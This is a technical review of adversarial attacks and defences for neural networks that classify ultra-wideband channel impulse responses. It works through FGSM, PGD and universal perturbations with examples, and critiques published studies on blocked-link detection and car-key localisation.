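# Adversarial attacks and defences for neural classifiers of ultra-wideband channel impulse responses

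## Channel impulse responses, the networks that read them, and adversarial perturbations

Ultra-wideband (UWB) radio sends very short pulses over at least about 500 MHz of bandwidth. Phones, car keys, tracking tags and short-range radars use it, mostly to measure distance. A UWB receiver records a channel impulse response (CIR), which gives the received strength, and often the phase, of a pulse as a function of delay, with one peak for each propagation path the receiver can resolve. The pattern of peaks depends on the surroundings, so engineers train neural networks on it to tell blocked links from clear ones, locate a transmitter, or recognise an obstacle from its echo.

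Neural classifiers are vulnerable to adversarial perturbations, which are small changes to an input chosen to make the classifier err. These changes often succeed where random noise of the same size has no effect. Most of the theory comes from work on images, where the attacker edits pixels. An impulse response goes through more steps before it reaches the network. The radio channel shapes it, a chip estimates it, and software trims and rescales it. How much an attack matters depends on which of these steps the attacker can interfere with.

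### From a pulse to an impulse response

A UWB pulse lasts about two nanoseconds, long enough for the signal to travel 60 cm. Part of its energy goes straight from transmitter to receiver. The rest bounces off walls, floors and furniture first, so the receiver gets a series of copies, each with its own strength and delay. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-Driven Channel Representation for Wireless Localization*, write the response as a sum over paths:

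h(t) = Σ a_k δ(t − τ_k)

Here τ_k is the delay of path k, a_k is its complex amplitude (a strength and a phase), and δ is an idealised spike of zero width. Real spikes have width, and the finest delay difference a system can resolve is inversely proportional to its bandwidth. A 500 MHz UWB channel can separate paths whose lengths differ by roughly 60 cm, while a 20 MHz Wi-Fi channel needs a difference of about 15 m. UWB can therefore separate most of the reflections in an ordinary room, which merge at Wi-Fi bandwidth.

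Receivers estimate h(t) rather than measure it directly. *UWB Channel Impulse Responses for Positioning in Complex Environments* (Kram, Stahlke and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual method. The transmitter sends a known pseudo-random sequence s(t) whose correlation with itself is close to a single spike. The received signal is this sequence convolved with the channel, plus noise: y(t) = s(t) ∗ h(t) + n(t). Correlating y(t) with s(t) therefore gives an estimate of h(t), with some residual noise. The estimate is a list of numbers, called taps, at regular delays. On the DW1000, a widely used UWB chip from Qorvo, neighbouring taps are about one nanosecond apart.

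The chip calculates distance from the first path, since the direct route is the shortest. It takes the earliest peak above a threshold set higher than the noise, and converts the time of flight into metres using the speed of light. This goes wrong when something weakens the direct path. *On-device Detection of Wearer-induced NLOS on Chest-worn UWB Tags* (Gallacher, Le and colleagues, 2026) describes a response recorded with the wearer's body in the way. The true first path fell below the threshold, and the chip picked a reflection 48 taps later, which made the distance 14.42 m too long. But if the threshold is too low, the chip can mistake noise for the first path. At the lowest setting, this happened often on clear links and produced negative distances.

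Wi-Fi studies use a close relative of the CIR. Channel state information (CSI) records the channel frequency by frequency, and for a single antenna it is the Fourier transform of the impulse response:

H(f) = Σ a_k e^(−j2πfτ_k)

The impulse response and the frequency response carry the same information over the measured band, so results about one are relevant to the other. With the usual scaling, the Fourier transform preserves the total energy of a change but distributes it differently. For example, adding a peak of height 1 to a 64-tap impulse response produces a change of magnitude 1/8 at each of the 64 frequencies. A limit on the total energy of a perturbation therefore carries over from one form to the other, but a limit on its largest single value does not.

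### Clear links and blocked links

A link is line of sight (LOS) when the direct path between the two radios is clear, and non-line of sight (NLOS) when something blocks it. A typical LOS response has a tall early peak followed by a decaying tail. In an NLOS response, the early peak is smaller or missing, and the energy arrives in later reflections.

Kram and colleagues report three measured responses in the arbitrary units of their receiver. A clean LOS response peaked at 5,682, an LOS response with many reflections at 6,362, and an NLOS response at 816. Summed over all delays, the responses came to about 69,700, 82,300 and 54,200, respectively. The NLOS peak was therefore about a seventh of the clean LOS peak, but its total was less than a quarter lower. These are single examples, and the values will differ in other rooms, but they show why classifiers use the distribution of energy over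 delay as well as its amount.

A positioning system can use the label to discard ranges from NLOS links, prioritise anchors (the fixed radios) that have a clear view, or apply a correction. If an attacker makes a blocked link look clear, the system uses a distance that is probably too long. Making a clear link look blocked is a denial of service, because the system discards or needlessly corrects a good distance.

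A simple test for LOS requires no machine learning. Qorvo recommends subtracting the first-path power from the total received power, both in decibels, and treating the link as LOS if the difference is below 6 dB, NLOS if it is above 10 dB, and uncertain in between. Gallacher and colleagues tested 21 classifiers, comprising such rules, learned models and hybrids of the two, on 1.5 million measurements from chest-worn tags. Average accuracy ranged from 85.8% to 93.1%, so the simple rules were at most 7.3 percentage points less accurate than the neural networks.

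### What goes into the network

Some networks take the raw taps, usually in a window around the detected first path, because the full response is long and mostly noise. *Exploring the Potential of Spiking Neural Networks in UWB NLOS Identification* (2025) mentions two conventions for the DW1000, which take either 50 or 120 samples from the first path onwards. In *Machine and Deep Learning for Indoor UWB Jammer Localization* (2025), Fard, Kholghi and colleagues started from 300 complex taps, kept the first 100 because longer windows made their model worse, and split each tap into its magnitude and the sine and cosine of its phase. Convolutional networks, which slide small learned filters along the sequence, are the common choice for this kind of input. They can be small enough to run on the tag itself, as Gallacher and colleagues showed with one that fits in 8.4 kB of working memory.

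Other models take computed features, a handful of numbers that summarise the response. *Statistical LOS/NLOS Classification for UWB Channels* (2023) lists a typical set:

- energy, the sum of the squared taps;
- mean excess delay, the average delay weighted by power;
- root-mean-square delay spread, the standard deviation of delay under the same weighting;
- skewness and kurtosis, which measure how lopsided the values are and how far a few large ones dominate.

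Chips also report diagnostics, such as noise level and first-path amplitude, and the spiking-network study builds a ten-value vector from them. Small neural networks, decision trees and support vector machines can all take features as input.

The choice of input affects the classifier's security. When the input is raw taps, an attacker can make small changes to many values. Features are fewer, and all of them are computed from the same taps, so an attacker who alters the signal cannot set each feature independently.

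### The arithmetic of an attack

Here x is the network's input, y is its correct label, θ is the network's parameters and L(θ, x, y) is the loss, which training reduces and which grows as the output moves away from the correct label. A perturbation r is adversarial if it is within some budget ε and the classifier labels x correctly but x + r wrongly. The budget must be specified with a norm and units. The max norm limits the change in any single tap to ε. The Euclidean norm limits the square root of the total squared change, and is the natural choice for radio because it tracks transmitted energy.

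Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced the cheapest attack, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It computes how the loss changes with each input value, keeps only the signs, and takes one step of size ε:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The basic iterative method (BIM) of Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, replaces the single step by many small ones of size α. It recomputes the gradient each time and clips the result so that no value strays more than ε from the original:

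x₀ = x,  xₙ₊₁ = Clip_{x,ε}( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y)) )

Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made standard, is nearly the same procedure. It allows any set S of permitted perturbations and, after each step, moves the point back to the nearest permitted one, written Π:

xₙ₊₁ = Π_{x+S}( xₙ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xₙ, y)) )

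In practice, PGD also starts from a random point within the perturbation budget, often repeats this many times, and keeps the result that is worst for the classifier. When the loss surface is curved, the iterative methods can find errors that a single step misses.

All three need the gradient, and computing it requires the network's parameters. An attack that uses the parameters is called a white-box attack, and one that works without them is a black-box attack. Black-box attackers often train a substitute model and craft inputs that fool it. They then rely on transfer, meaning that an input that fools one network frequently fools another trained for the same task. Transfer can also be used to attack decision trees, which have no useful gradient because their outputs change in jumps.

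A small example shows why this works at all. Suppose a response has eight taps:

(10, 3, 2, 1, 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5)

Suppose a crude classifier computes its score as the first tap minus the sum of the others, and a positive score means LOS. Here the first tap is 10 and the others sum to 9, so the score is +1 and the link is classified as LOS by a thin margin.

Because the loss rises as the score falls, FGSM with ε = 0.2 lowers the first tap by 0.2 and raises each of the others by 0.2. The taps become (9.8, 3.2, 2.2, 1.2, 1.2, 1.2, 0.7, 0.7) and the score becomes 9.8 − 10.4 = −0.6, so the classifier outputs NLOS. Each tap changed by only 0.2, but all eight changes lowered the score, by 1.6 in total. For a linear score like this one, no other perturbation within the same max-norm budget lowers the score further, and iterative methods reach the same point more slowly.

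The signs of random noise are not coordinated in this way. If a coin toss decides the sign of each 0.2 step, the label flips only when at least seven of the eight signs point in the harmful direction, which happens in 9 of the 256 possible patterns, or 3.5%. The gap between FGSM and random noise widens as the input gets longer. With 120 taps and weights of the same size, an FGSM step of 0.2 would shift the score by 24, while random signs would typically shift it by about 2. Goodfellow and colleagues made this argument for linear models and proposed that neural networks behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

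### Measuring the size and the success of an attack

A budget of 0.2 means little until one knows how big the signal is. Sadeghi and Larsson (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Deep-Learning Based Radio Signal Classification*, proposed the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the power of the perturbation divided by the power of the clean signal. Over inputs of equal length this is also the ratio of their energies:

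PSR = 10 · log₁₀( ‖r‖² / ‖x‖² ) dB

In the example, the perturbation has energy 8 × 0.04 = 0.32 and the clean response has energy 116.5, which gives a PSR of about −25.6 dB. The direct path alone holds 100 of those 116.5 units, while the last two taps rise from 0.5 to 0.7, a change of 40%. When the first path is strong, a perturbation with a very low PSR can still cause large relative changes in the tail.

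Sadeghi and Larsson paired the PSR with a perturbation-to-noise ratio, which in decibels equals the PSR plus the signal-to-noise ratio. They consider a perturbation nearly imperceptible to the receiver when it is no stronger than the noise. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 20 dB, the example perturbation would be 5.6 dB weaker than the noise, but at 30 dB it would be 4.4 dB stronger, so an attack that is hidden on a poor link can be noticeable on a better one.

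Attack success rates can mislead because researchers define them differently. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* (2025) defines the success rate of an untargeted attack (one that accepts any wrong label) as the share of test signals whose predicted label differs from the true one. Under that definition, a classifier with 90% clean accuracy has a 10% attack success rate before any attack. Other researchers count the signals whose predicted label changes under attack, or consider only signals that the classifier originally labelled correctly. The three definitions give similar rates when clean accuracy is close to 100% and diverge as it falls.

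### One perturbation for every input

FGSM and PGD build a fresh perturbation for each input, so the attacker has to know the input in advance. Over the air that is a lot to ask, as the response depends on where everybody happens to be standing. A universal perturbation removes the requirement. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, define it as a single vector v that stays within a norm limit and changes the classifier's output C on most inputs:

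‖v‖ ≤ ε and P( C(x + v) ≠ C(x) ) ≥ 1 − ρ

The target fooling rate is 1 − ρ. Their algorithm goes through a set of sample inputs. Whenever the current v fails to change an input's label, the algorithm finds the smallest extra perturbation that moves that input across the decision boundary, adds it to v, and shrinks the result back inside the budget. On six image networks, vectors computed from 10,000 images changed the labels of 78% to 94% of images not used to compute them.

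The eight-tap classifier's gradient is the same for every input, so a single FGSM pattern (−0.2, then +0.2 seven times) is a universal perturbation. It turns every LOS response with a score below 1.6 into NLOS. It also lowers the scores of responses that are already NLOS, so changing their class requires the opposite pattern. A real network's gradient varies between inputs, so how well one perturbation works across inputs has to be measured for each system.

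### Training against attacks

The most common defence is adversarial training: training on perturbed inputs computed against the model being trained. Mądry and colleagues state the aim as a min-max problem:

min over θ of E₍ₓ,ᵧ₎ [ max over r in S of L(θ, x + r, y) ]

The inner maximisation is the attack, which finds the worst permitted perturbation for the current model. The outer minimisation adjusts the parameters so that the loss is low even under this perturbation. The two alternate throughout training, so the perturbations are updated as the network changes. Mixing a fixed batch of old adversarial examples into the training data is a weaker defence.

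Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM for the inner step on handwritten digits, and the error rate on FGSM inputs fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same maximum size barely helped, leaving the error rate between 86.2% and 90.4%. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner step and reported more than 89% accuracy on digits against the strongest attacks they tried. The corresponding accuracy on small colour photographs, a harder task, was 46%.

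The effect of the method is easy to see for a linear score. The worst-case loss of margin is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which in the example is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. A classifier that compared the first tap with only the second and third would score 10 − 3 − 2 = 5 on the same response, and the worst perturbation would lower that score by 0.6, because the classifier ignores the other five taps. Without the tail, however, it may fail to recognise some blocked links, which can reduce clean accuracy.

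The method protects, at best, against perturbations in the set S used in training, not those of another size or shape. Tests of a defence should also use an adaptive attack, one designed with knowledge of the defence. When Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a network on universal perturbations and then computed a new one against the updated network, the fooling rate fell only from 93.7% to 76.2%.

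"Domain-adversarial" training adapts a model to new rooms. Fard and colleagues used it, with some labelled data from a new furniture layout, to locate a jammer with a mean error of 34.67 cm, compared with 207.99 cm for a model trained only on the old layout. The adversary is a second network that learns to classify which layout a response came from, so the method is not a defence against attackers who perturb the input.

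### Three points of attack

Every formula so far adds r directly to x, which assumes that the attacker can feed numbers straight into the model. Kurakin and colleagues pointed out that earlier work on neural networks had made this assumption, while many deployed systems take their input from a sensor. They printed adversarial images, photographed them with a phone, and found that a large fraction still fooled the classifier. An attacker can interfere with a UWB system at three points, which require very different capabilities.

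An attacker on the radio channel has a transmitter and nothing else. Let u(t) be the waveform it sends and g(t) the channel from attacker to receiver. Put through the correlation that Kram and colleagues describe, the estimate becomes

ĥ(t) ≈ h(t) + u(t) ∗ g(t) ∗ s(−t) + noise

The middle term is the perturbation, and the attacker controls only u(t). The path to the receiver changes the strength and phase of u(t) and adds echoes. *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) accounts for these effects in the design of the attack. The correlation then spreads out anything that does not resemble the known sequence.

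Timing is the other difficulty. A perturbation printed on a picture stays aligned with it, but one sent from a second transmitter may arrive too early or too late. Shifting the eight-tap pattern by one tap, with the last value wrapped round to the front, changes the final score from −0.6 to +0.2, so the link is still classified as LOS. The attacker must control phase even more precisely. At 6.5 GHz, a common UWB frequency, the wavelength is 4.6 cm, so an error of 2.3 cm in path length turns an intended subtraction into an addition. An attacker who gets every amplitude right but has no control over phase would do worse than the coin-tossing attacker above.

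An attacker with access to the data between receiver and model can alter the impulse response after the chip has produced it. In many systems, a processor reads the response out of the radio chip over a serial link, and some installations then send it to a more powerful machine for classification. Compromised firmware or a compromised gateway could rewrite any tap without having to control the phase or timing of a radio signal. The altered response must still pass through any later trimming and scaling, and it must agree with the chip's other diagnostics if the system checks them.

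An attacker can modify the model's input array after all preprocessing. This attack is the easiest to compute and the hardest to carry out, because it requires write access to the array's memory, and somebody with that access could probably overwrite the output as well. It also permits inputs that no radio could produce. In the format that Fard and colleagues use, for example, the squares of the sine and cosine values of each tap must sum to 1 before scaling, but a perturbation of the array can violate this constraint. Preprocessing can also change the units of the perturbation budget. If the software has divided each tap by its standard deviation, a budget of 0.2 means a fifth of a standard deviation, which is a large physical change at some taps and a tiny one at others.

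An attack computed on the array shows how sensitive the model is and gives an approximate upper bound on what a radio attacker with the same budget could achieve. It is a mistake to report its success rate as that of a transmitted attack.

### Shapes a perturbation can take

Different perturbations of the same CIR can lower the score by the same amount. The table gives three that lower the score of the eight-tap example by 1.6, to −0.6.

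| Shape | Change to the taps | Largest change | PSR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low-level change across all taps | first tap −0.2, the other seven +0.2 | 0.2 | −25.6 dB |
| Short burst | four neighbouring later taps +0.4 | 0.4 | −22.6 dB |
| Added peak | one later tap +1.6 | 1.6 | −16.6 dB |

The spread-out change uses the least energy, and FGSM and PGD produce it under a max-norm limit. It is also the hardest to send, because the attacker must control every tap at once. However, the attacker may not need to change every tap. Leaving the first tap alone and only adding to the other seven still lowers the score to −0.4, and adding to the tail is easier than cancelling part of a strong direct path.

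An added peak needs eight times the energy of the spread-out change, but it looks like an ordinary reflection, such as one from a metal cabinet. To make one over the air, an attacker sends a copy of the known sequence at the right delay, and the receiver's correlation turns the copy into a peak. A network trained against changes of up to 0.2 per tap has no guarantee against a peak of 1.6, which is far above that limit. A peak placed before the true first path can also shift every tap the network receives, because the chip may mistake the peak for the direct path and many networks start their window at the detected first path.

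A short burst falls between the two. In an obstacle radar that classifies the received echo directly, short noise stays short in the classifier's input. Guesmi and Alouani (2022), in *Adversarial Attack on Radar-based Environment Perception Systems*, limited the duration of their noise to make it harder to detect. A ranging receiver first correlates the received signal, which generally spreads a short burst at the antenna over many taps.

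The fourth possibility is to change the features, which matters when the model never receives the taps, as in one of the published attacks on car-key localisation. An attacker with access to the feature vector can change each entry independently, whereas one who changes the signal can only produce feature values that follow from the taps. The FGSM change in the example leaves the energy almost unchanged, at 116.4 compared with 116.5, but raises the mean excess delay by about 35%, from 0.28 to 0.37 taps. A simplified version of Qorvo's power rule, total energy over first-tap energy, rises from 0.7 to 0.8 dB and stays well within the LOS range. The attacker would need a PSR of nearly +4 dB, more than twice the energy of the signal, to raise that ratio to the "uncertain" mark at 6 dB by adding energy at later, empty delays. A feature attack that changes one value and holds the rest fixed may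 therefore describe a response that no set of taps can produce.

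## A one-step attack on a classifier of blocked and clear links

Ftaimi and Mazri (2023), in *Examining Adversarial Examples Impact on Artificial Intelligence Based Blockage Prediction Systems*, attacked a network that separates LOS links from NLOS links. They believed they were the first to do this for UWB. Their white-box attack, the single-step FGSM, raised the root mean square error (RMSE) of the network's output from 0.26 to 0.82. The effect on a positioning system is hard to judge because they reported no accuracy under attack and computed no positions.

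### The data and the classifier

The measurements come from a public data set that Bregar and colleagues recorded with DW1000-based hardware at seven indoor sites: two offices, a small apartment, a workshop, a kitchen with a living room, a bedroom and a boiler room. They took 3,000 LOS and 3,000 NLOS measurements at each site, 42,000 in total. Since the classes are balanced, guessing gives 50% accuracy.

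Ftaimi and Mazri trained on 33,600 measurements and kept 8,400 for validation. They scored each input variable separately with a chi-squared test, which measures how strongly the variable depends on the label, and gave the network only the best 4%, or 41 features. They do not list these features, but if 41 is 4% of the total, they started with about 1,025 variables. That is close to the 1,024 taps that *Exploring the Potential of Spiking Neural Networks in UWB NLOS Identification* gives for a full DW1000 response at one of the chip's two pulse rates, so most of the selected features are probably individual taps rather than summaries such as delay spread.

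The network has six layers and ends in a sigmoid unit, whose output lies between 0 (LOS) and 1 (NLOS). Its test accuracy was 91%, compared with 78.9% to 82.6% for five supervised networks from earlier work that the spiking-network study lists for the same data set. Feature selection may explain part of the gap. The evaluation may also have inflated the accuracy, since Ftaimi and Mazri tuned the number of layers and neurons for accuracy and describe only one held-out portion of the data. They do not mention keeping any site out of training, so the 91% probably applies to rooms that were also in the training data.

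### The attack

FGSM shifted each of the 41 features up or down by the same amount, ε. Ftaimi and Mazri describe an attacker with an illicit transmitter, but in their experiment they perturbed the model's input directly, after feature selection. They did not restrict the perturbed features to combinations of values that a real signal could produce.

They also do not state the units of ε. A change of 0.08 would be trivial on raw taps, which can reach the thousands, so they probably rescaled the features first. If they mapped each feature to the range from 0 to 1, ε = 0.08 would mean 8% of that range. If they divided by the standard deviation, the change would be much smaller. A reader would need the scaling constants to convert either figure into a perturbation-to-signal ratio.

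The RMSE rose from 0.26 on clean inputs to 0.42 at ε = 0.01, 0.58 at ε = 0.02 and 0.82 at ε = 0.08, then stayed there up to ε = 0.1. (Ftaimi and Mazri's discussion attaches the 0.42 to ε = 0.001, which looks like a slip, and calls the growth exponential, which their table contradicts.) An attack that made the network confidently wrong on every input would bring the RMSE close to 1. The plateau may reflect the limits of a single step, and an iterative attack such as PGD might have raised the RMSE further, but they did not try one. They also did not test random noise of the same size, so their results don't show how much of the error came from the chosen direction of the perturbation and how much from the network's general fragility.

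### What the root mean square error hides

RMSE is an unusual measure for a classifier. With p as the network's output and y as the true label, 0 or 1, it is

RMSE = √( mean of (p − y)² )

A network that always output 0.5 would score 0.5. A score of 0.82 is much worse, and the network can only reach it by being confidently wrong on many inputs.

The number of wrong labels is another matter. Suppose the system reports NLOS when p is above 0.5. Each wrong label then contributes between 0.25 and 1 to the mean of the squares, and each correct label contributes between 0 and 0.25. If e is the share of wrong labels, it follows that

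(RMSE² − 0.25) / 0.75 ≤ e ≤ 4 · RMSE²

The table applies these bounds to the published values. Its last column gives RMSE², which equals the error rate if every output is very close to 0 or 1.

| ε | RMSE | Lowest possible error rate | Highest possible error rate | Error rate if all outputs are near 0 or 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (clean) | 0.26 | 0% | 27% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 0.42 | 0% | 71% | 18% |
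| 0.02 | 0.58 | 12% | 100% | 34% |
| 0.04 | 0.75 | 42% | 100% | 56% |
| 0.06 | 0.80 | 52% | 100% | 64% |
| 0.08 | 0.82 | 56% | 100% | 67% |

On clean inputs the true error rate is 9%, slightly above the 7% in the last column, so that column is a reasonable rough guide there. Nobody can check it under attack. At ε = 0.08 the network certainly did worse than guessing. At ε = 0.01, which Ftaimi and Mazri cite as evidence that even small perturbations do significant damage, the RMSE is compatible with both no wrong labels and 71% wrong labels.

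The RMSE also combines the two kinds of mistake. An error rate of 56% could mean the attack made every blocked link look clear and one clear link in eight look blocked, or the reverse. A positioning system would respond very differently in the two cases.

### From a wrong label to a wrong position

Put four anchors at the corners of a square room with 10 m sides: A at (0, 0), B at (10, 0), C at (0, 10) and D at (10, 10). The tag is at (4, 3), so the squared distances to the anchors are 25, 45, 65 and 85. From four measured ranges r, a standard linear least-squares method estimates the position as

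x = (r_A² + r_C² − r_B² − r_D² + 200) / 40

y = (r_A² + r_B² − r_C² − r_D² + 200) / 40

With perfect ranges this gives (4, 3). Suppose something blocks the link to B and makes its range 2 m too long, at 8.71 m instead of 6.71 m. If the classifier correctly labels the link NLOS, the system drops it, and the other three ranges still give (4, 3). If an attack makes the classifier label the link clear, the system keeps the bad range and puts the tag at (3.23, 3.77), 1.09 m from its true position.

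If the attacker also makes the good link D look blocked, the system keeps only A, C and B, whose range is bad, and the error rises to 1.54 m. Making good links look blocked can do harm even when every range is correct. If A and D look blocked, the system has only B and C, whose ranges fit both (4, 3) and (7, 6). Both points are inside the room, 4.24 m apart.

Real ranges can be wrong by much more than 2 m. In their work on chest-worn tags, Gallacher and colleagues also measured the errors in the ranges that each classifier labelled LOS. On one radio channel with the chip's default settings, the 99th percentile of these errors was 0.18 m for the best classifiers and 6.51 m for the worst. An extra 6.51 m on the link to B would move the estimated position by 4.59 m. The most accurate classifiers did not always have the smallest errors in their LOS ranges, so even without an attacker, accuracy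 does not reliably show how much harm wrong labels cause.

Classification accuracy is a worse guide to the harm done by wrong labels when there is an attacker. Gallacher and colleagues found that ordinary mistakes cluster at body angles where the wearer only partly blocks the link. Accuracy there fell to between 53% and 70%, but range errors averaged less than 0.18 m. When the body blocked the link fully and range errors were large, accuracy was close to 100%. Most natural mistakes therefore do little harm. An attacker would instead target the fully blocked links, where a single wrong label can lead to a range error of metres. The same 10% error rate could thus do far more damage under attack.

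### Encryption as a defence

Ftaimi and Mazri propose encrypting the data that the anchors send to the server that runs the network. Each anchor encrypts its measurement with the server's public key, and the server decrypts it with its private key before classification. They prefer this to adversarial training because a defender cannot train against every method an attacker might use, and because training on several kinds of attack can reduce accuracy. They argue that encryption works whatever method the attacker uses to compute the perturbation.

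That is true only for an attacker who needs to read or alter the data on that link. If the perturbation r enters at the antenna, the anchor measures x + r and encrypts it faithfully, and the server recovers exactly what the anchor sent:

Decrypt(Encrypt(x + r)) = x + r

The network then receives the same perturbed input as before. Ftaimi and Mazri motivate their study with illicit transmitters, so the defence does not stop the attacker they describe. It also does not stop someone who controls an anchor's firmware and can change the measurement before encryption, or someone who can write to the server's memory after decryption.

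Even on the link itself, public-key encryption alone does not show who sent a message. Anyone may hold the public key, so a forger can invent a measurement, encrypt it correctly and send it to the server in an anchor's name, and the server will decrypt it successfully. Detecting manipulation requires authentication, although Ftaimi and Mazri write that encryption helps to prevent undetected manipulation. Each anchor would have to sign its messages with its own private key, or attach a code computed from a secret it shares with the server. Messages would also need a counter or timestamp, so that the server could reject a genuine message that an attacker had recorded and sent again.

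Secrecy offers some protection, because an attacker who cannot read the measurements cannot compute an FGSM step for them. The attacker can still prepare a universal perturbation from other data, such as the public data set used here. *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification* examines such perturbations against networks that recognise a transmitter by its hardware imperfections, using different substitute networks and substitute devices, and also in real time.

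Ftaimi and Mazri did not implement their defence, and they leave measuring its delay and protection to future work. They write the server's reply time as the sum of transmission, encryption, decryption and processing times, and propose choosing the algorithm that minimises encryption plus decryption time. The formula has no term for security, so following it alone would mean choosing the fastest algorithm, however weak, although they also call for a high level of privacy. With authentication added, the scheme would be a sensible way to secure the link between anchor and server, but it would not make the classifier more robust.

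### Newer classifiers

Since 2023, work on NLOS classifiers has mostly aimed to reduce computation and improve accuracy in unfamiliar rooms. Some of the newer designs also happen to change what an attacker would have to do.

One change is to run the classifier on the tag, which removes the link that Ftaimi and Mazri wanted to encrypt. The convolutional network that Gallacher and colleagues tested has only 659 parameters and reads 20 taps around the first path. It takes 3.6 milliseconds and 87 microjoules per decision, while the least demanding rule based on the chip's own diagnostics takes 0.14 milliseconds and 2.3 microjoules. However, the antenna is as exposed as before, and an attacker who buys a tag may be able to copy the network out of its memory, which would make a white-box attack realistic.

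Gallacher and colleagues also built "consensus" classifiers, which label a link LOS only if a simple rule and a learned model both do. On two of the three radio channels, these gave the best accuracy for people moving freely. To make a blocked link look clear, an attacker would have to fool both components with one perturbation. Making a clear link look blocked would be easier than against either component alone, because fooling either one would be enough. This might be a good trade for a system with more anchors than it needs, but it is untested, as none of the study's seven research questions concerns an attacker.

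The spiking-network study from December 2025 aims to use even less energy. Spiking networks compute with brief all-or-nothing pulses, so most of their units are idle at any moment. The study's network passes the chip's diagnostics and the taps through two random, untrained networks and learns only the final stage, without labels. It reached 81.8% on the data set that Ftaimi and Mazri used. Its developers estimate from published energy data that it would use 0.11 microjoules per decision on a specialised chip.

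The network relied heavily on the diagnostics, scoring 77.0% with the ten diagnostic values alone and 60.3% with 120 taps alone. An attacker who altered only the taps in transit might therefore have little influence on this model, whereas a radio attacker would affect both taps and diagnostics. The study did not test any attacks. The network's all-or-nothing pulses make gradients hard to compute, but an attacker could still develop an attack on an ordinary network and transfer it to this one.

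In *Domain-Adversarial Neural Network for UWB NLOS Identification in Multiple Environments*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) address the drop in accuracy when a classifier is used in a new place. They recorded 7,200 measurements in each of three places: an underground garage where a concrete wall blocked the link, a corridor where a person blocked it, and a lobby with a glass door. Their network combines all 1,016 taps with 11 computed features. Trained and tested in the same place, it reached an accuracy of 97.85% in the garage, 99.21% in the corridor and 93.26% in the lobby. When the network was trained in the garage, its accuracy fell to 75.89% in the corridor and 72.75% in the lobby.

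Domain-adversarial training raised these figures slightly, to 77.00% and 72.84%. The comparison is inexact, because Jiang and colleagues tested the plain network on all the measurements from the new place and the adapted one on a fifth of them. Adding 5% of the new place's training samples helped far more, raising accuracy to 92.50% in the corridor and 81.76% in the lobby.

Jiang and colleagues did not test their network against an attacker either, but its accuracy fell by about 22 percentage points when they moved from the garage to the corridor and changed the obstacle. An attack study that trains and tests in the same rooms, as Ftaimi and Mazri's appears to, starts from a clean accuracy that a deployed system may not have.

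## Locating a car key from raw impulse responses

Ftaimi and Mazri proposed a defence but did not build it. Kolli, Mirza and colleagues had already built and tested one for a different UWB task, locating a car key, in *Test-time Adversarial Detection and Robustness for Localizing Humans Using Ultra Wide Band* (2022). Their defence checks each input for signs of tampering and rescales suspicious inputs before classifying them. In 2023, Kolli and colleagues presented the same method at a signal-processing conference and added a comparison with adversarial training.

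Kolli and colleagues report that the defence detects at least 98% of attacked inputs and keeps accuracy at 56% or above, while the undefended network's accuracy falls to 6%. These figures probably overstate the protection. The measured effects of the attacks follow patterns that usually mean an attack is not working properly, and the paper reports no attack designed with knowledge of the defence.

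### The car, the data and the network

A car with a digital key must detect whether the key is outside or on the driver's seat, because it should not start for someone standing on the pavement. Kolli and colleagues placed four UWB sensors around a car and two inside it. Each sensor supplies a CIR of 1,024 taps, so one sample has 6,144 values. The network assigns the sample to one of six positions: back, back seat, driver seat, front, left or right.

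The data set has 461 samples. Kolli and colleagues shuffled them, trained on 231 and attacked the other 230. One percentage point of accuracy is therefore about two samples, and an accuracy of 82% has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 77% to 87%. Kolli and colleagues don't mention using a second car or a separate recording session for testing.

The network splits the 1,024 delay taps into four stretches of 256 and sends each stretch, for all six sensors, through its own block. Each block first applies batch normalisation, which shifts and scales values using averages collected during training. It then subtracts the mean and a measure of spread, both taken along the delay axis. The network joins the four outputs, passes them through a single 3 × 3 filter and feeds the result to a softmax layer, which turns six scores into six probabilities. The file takes only 162.1 kB. At four bytes per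 weight, one weight for each combination of tap, sensor and class would take 147 kB, so the last layer probably makes up nearly all of the network.

This design is close to a linear classifier. Once training has fixed the averages, batch normalisation is a constant shift and scale, and the filter and last layer compute weighted sums. The subtraction of the spread is the only clearly non-linear step before the softmax, unless the filter has an activation function that Kolli and colleagues don't mention. In a linear classifier, as the eight-tap example showed, FGSM already finds the worst perturbation within a max-norm budget. (The group's later network, described by Kolli, Casamassima and colleagues (2024) in *Robust Localization of Key Fob Using Channel Impulse Response*, takes computed features instead of taps.)

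### The size of the perturbations

Kolli and colleagues fed the network raw taps, with values between −3,000 and 3,000, and tested 15 evenly spaced values of ε from 0 to 10. Relative to the input range, these perturbations are smaller than those in image attacks, where ε usually lies between 8/255 and 64/255. An ε of 10 is 0.17% of the range of the taps, while 8/255 is 3.1% of the range of a pixel, about 19 times more. Kolli and colleagues call their ε range very high compared with image attacks, but this is true only of the unscaled values. The perturbation may still be large relative to the weak taps in the tail, but they do not report the noise level.

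They also do not report signal energies, but the stated range allows a rough bound on the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR). At ε = 10, FGSM adds energy of 6,144 × 100 = 614,400. A single tap at 3,000 has energy of 9,000,000. Any sample with such a tap has a PSR of −11.7 dB or less at ε = 10, the largest budget, and −22.5 dB or less at ε = 2.86, where the undefended network already has only 9% accuracy.

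They chose raw inputs because a network trained on normalised ones was very vulnerable to attack, though just as accurate on clean samples. They do not say whether they rescaled ε for that comparison. If they kept the same values, a perturbation of 10 would have far exceeded inputs scaled between 0 and 1, and the comparison would not measure robustness.

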